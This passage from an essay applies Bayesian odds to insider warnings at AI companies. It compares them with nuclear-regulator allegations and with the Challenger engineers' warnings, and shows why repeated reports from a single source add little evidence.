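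The first insider multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. That gives a probability of 31%, close to the 33% for anonymous hotline reports and for merger rumours. Those published rates already account for somebody having spoken, so a reader who starts from 33% and then applies the factor of four would count the first insider twice.

The second article raises the probability by less than two points. Once the insider has decided to talk, the second newspaper will hear the same story whether it is true or not. Its editors might catch an occasional falsehood, which is why the chance of a second article is 60% if the story is true and 55% if it is false. If the second article had come from another insider who knew of the advice independently and was just as reliable, it would have multiplied the odds by four again and raised the probability to 64%. Most retellings of the GPT-4 Turbo episode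 are like the second article, because they go back to the same source, Mira Murati.

Ahern and Sosyura found that merger rumours were more likely to come true when more articles covered them on the first day. Some of the newspapers probably had their own sources, and others may have repeated only the rumours they found believable. Wider coverage is useful evidence to the extent that somebody checked the rumour.

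The email raises the probability most because such an email would rarely exist if the accusation were false. The 1% allows for a forgery or, more likely, a Pinto-style mistake, such as an email about another model. If readers made that kind of mistake with 10% of such emails, the final probability would be 59% instead of 94%. The result also depends on the starting probability. A reader who began at 2% would reach only about 8% after both articles, but 73% after the email.

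Even at 94%, the example establishes only that someone gave a warning and that it reached the decision-maker, the first two parts of the five-part test.

### Where AI companies differ

The nuclear regulator's staff log every allegation they receive, including those that are never confirmed, so they can calculate the share that proves right. Nobody has a comparable count of warnings inside AI companies. Readers therefore cannot apply a 22% or 33% rate from a complete log to the few AI warnings that become public. The rate for those could be much higher or lower.

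The complaints also differ. A nuclear worker usually alleges a rule violation, which an inspector can check. AI staff have mostly complained that a test was too short or a model not ready, under policies their own company wrote. An investigator could confirm that someone gave a warning without being able to say whether it was justified.

Challenger differs from AI launches in other ways. Thiokol's engineers had 24 flights to learn from and warned about one part in one kind of weather. AI companies change their models every few months, and a tester may not be able to say which failure to expect. Challenger's failure was also unmistakable. Cameras filmed it, divers recovered the broken joint, and a presidential commission had the documents and witnesses within weeks. When someone claims a chatbot caused harm, the company usually holds the best records and may dispute the claim, as in the Raine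 family's lawsuit.
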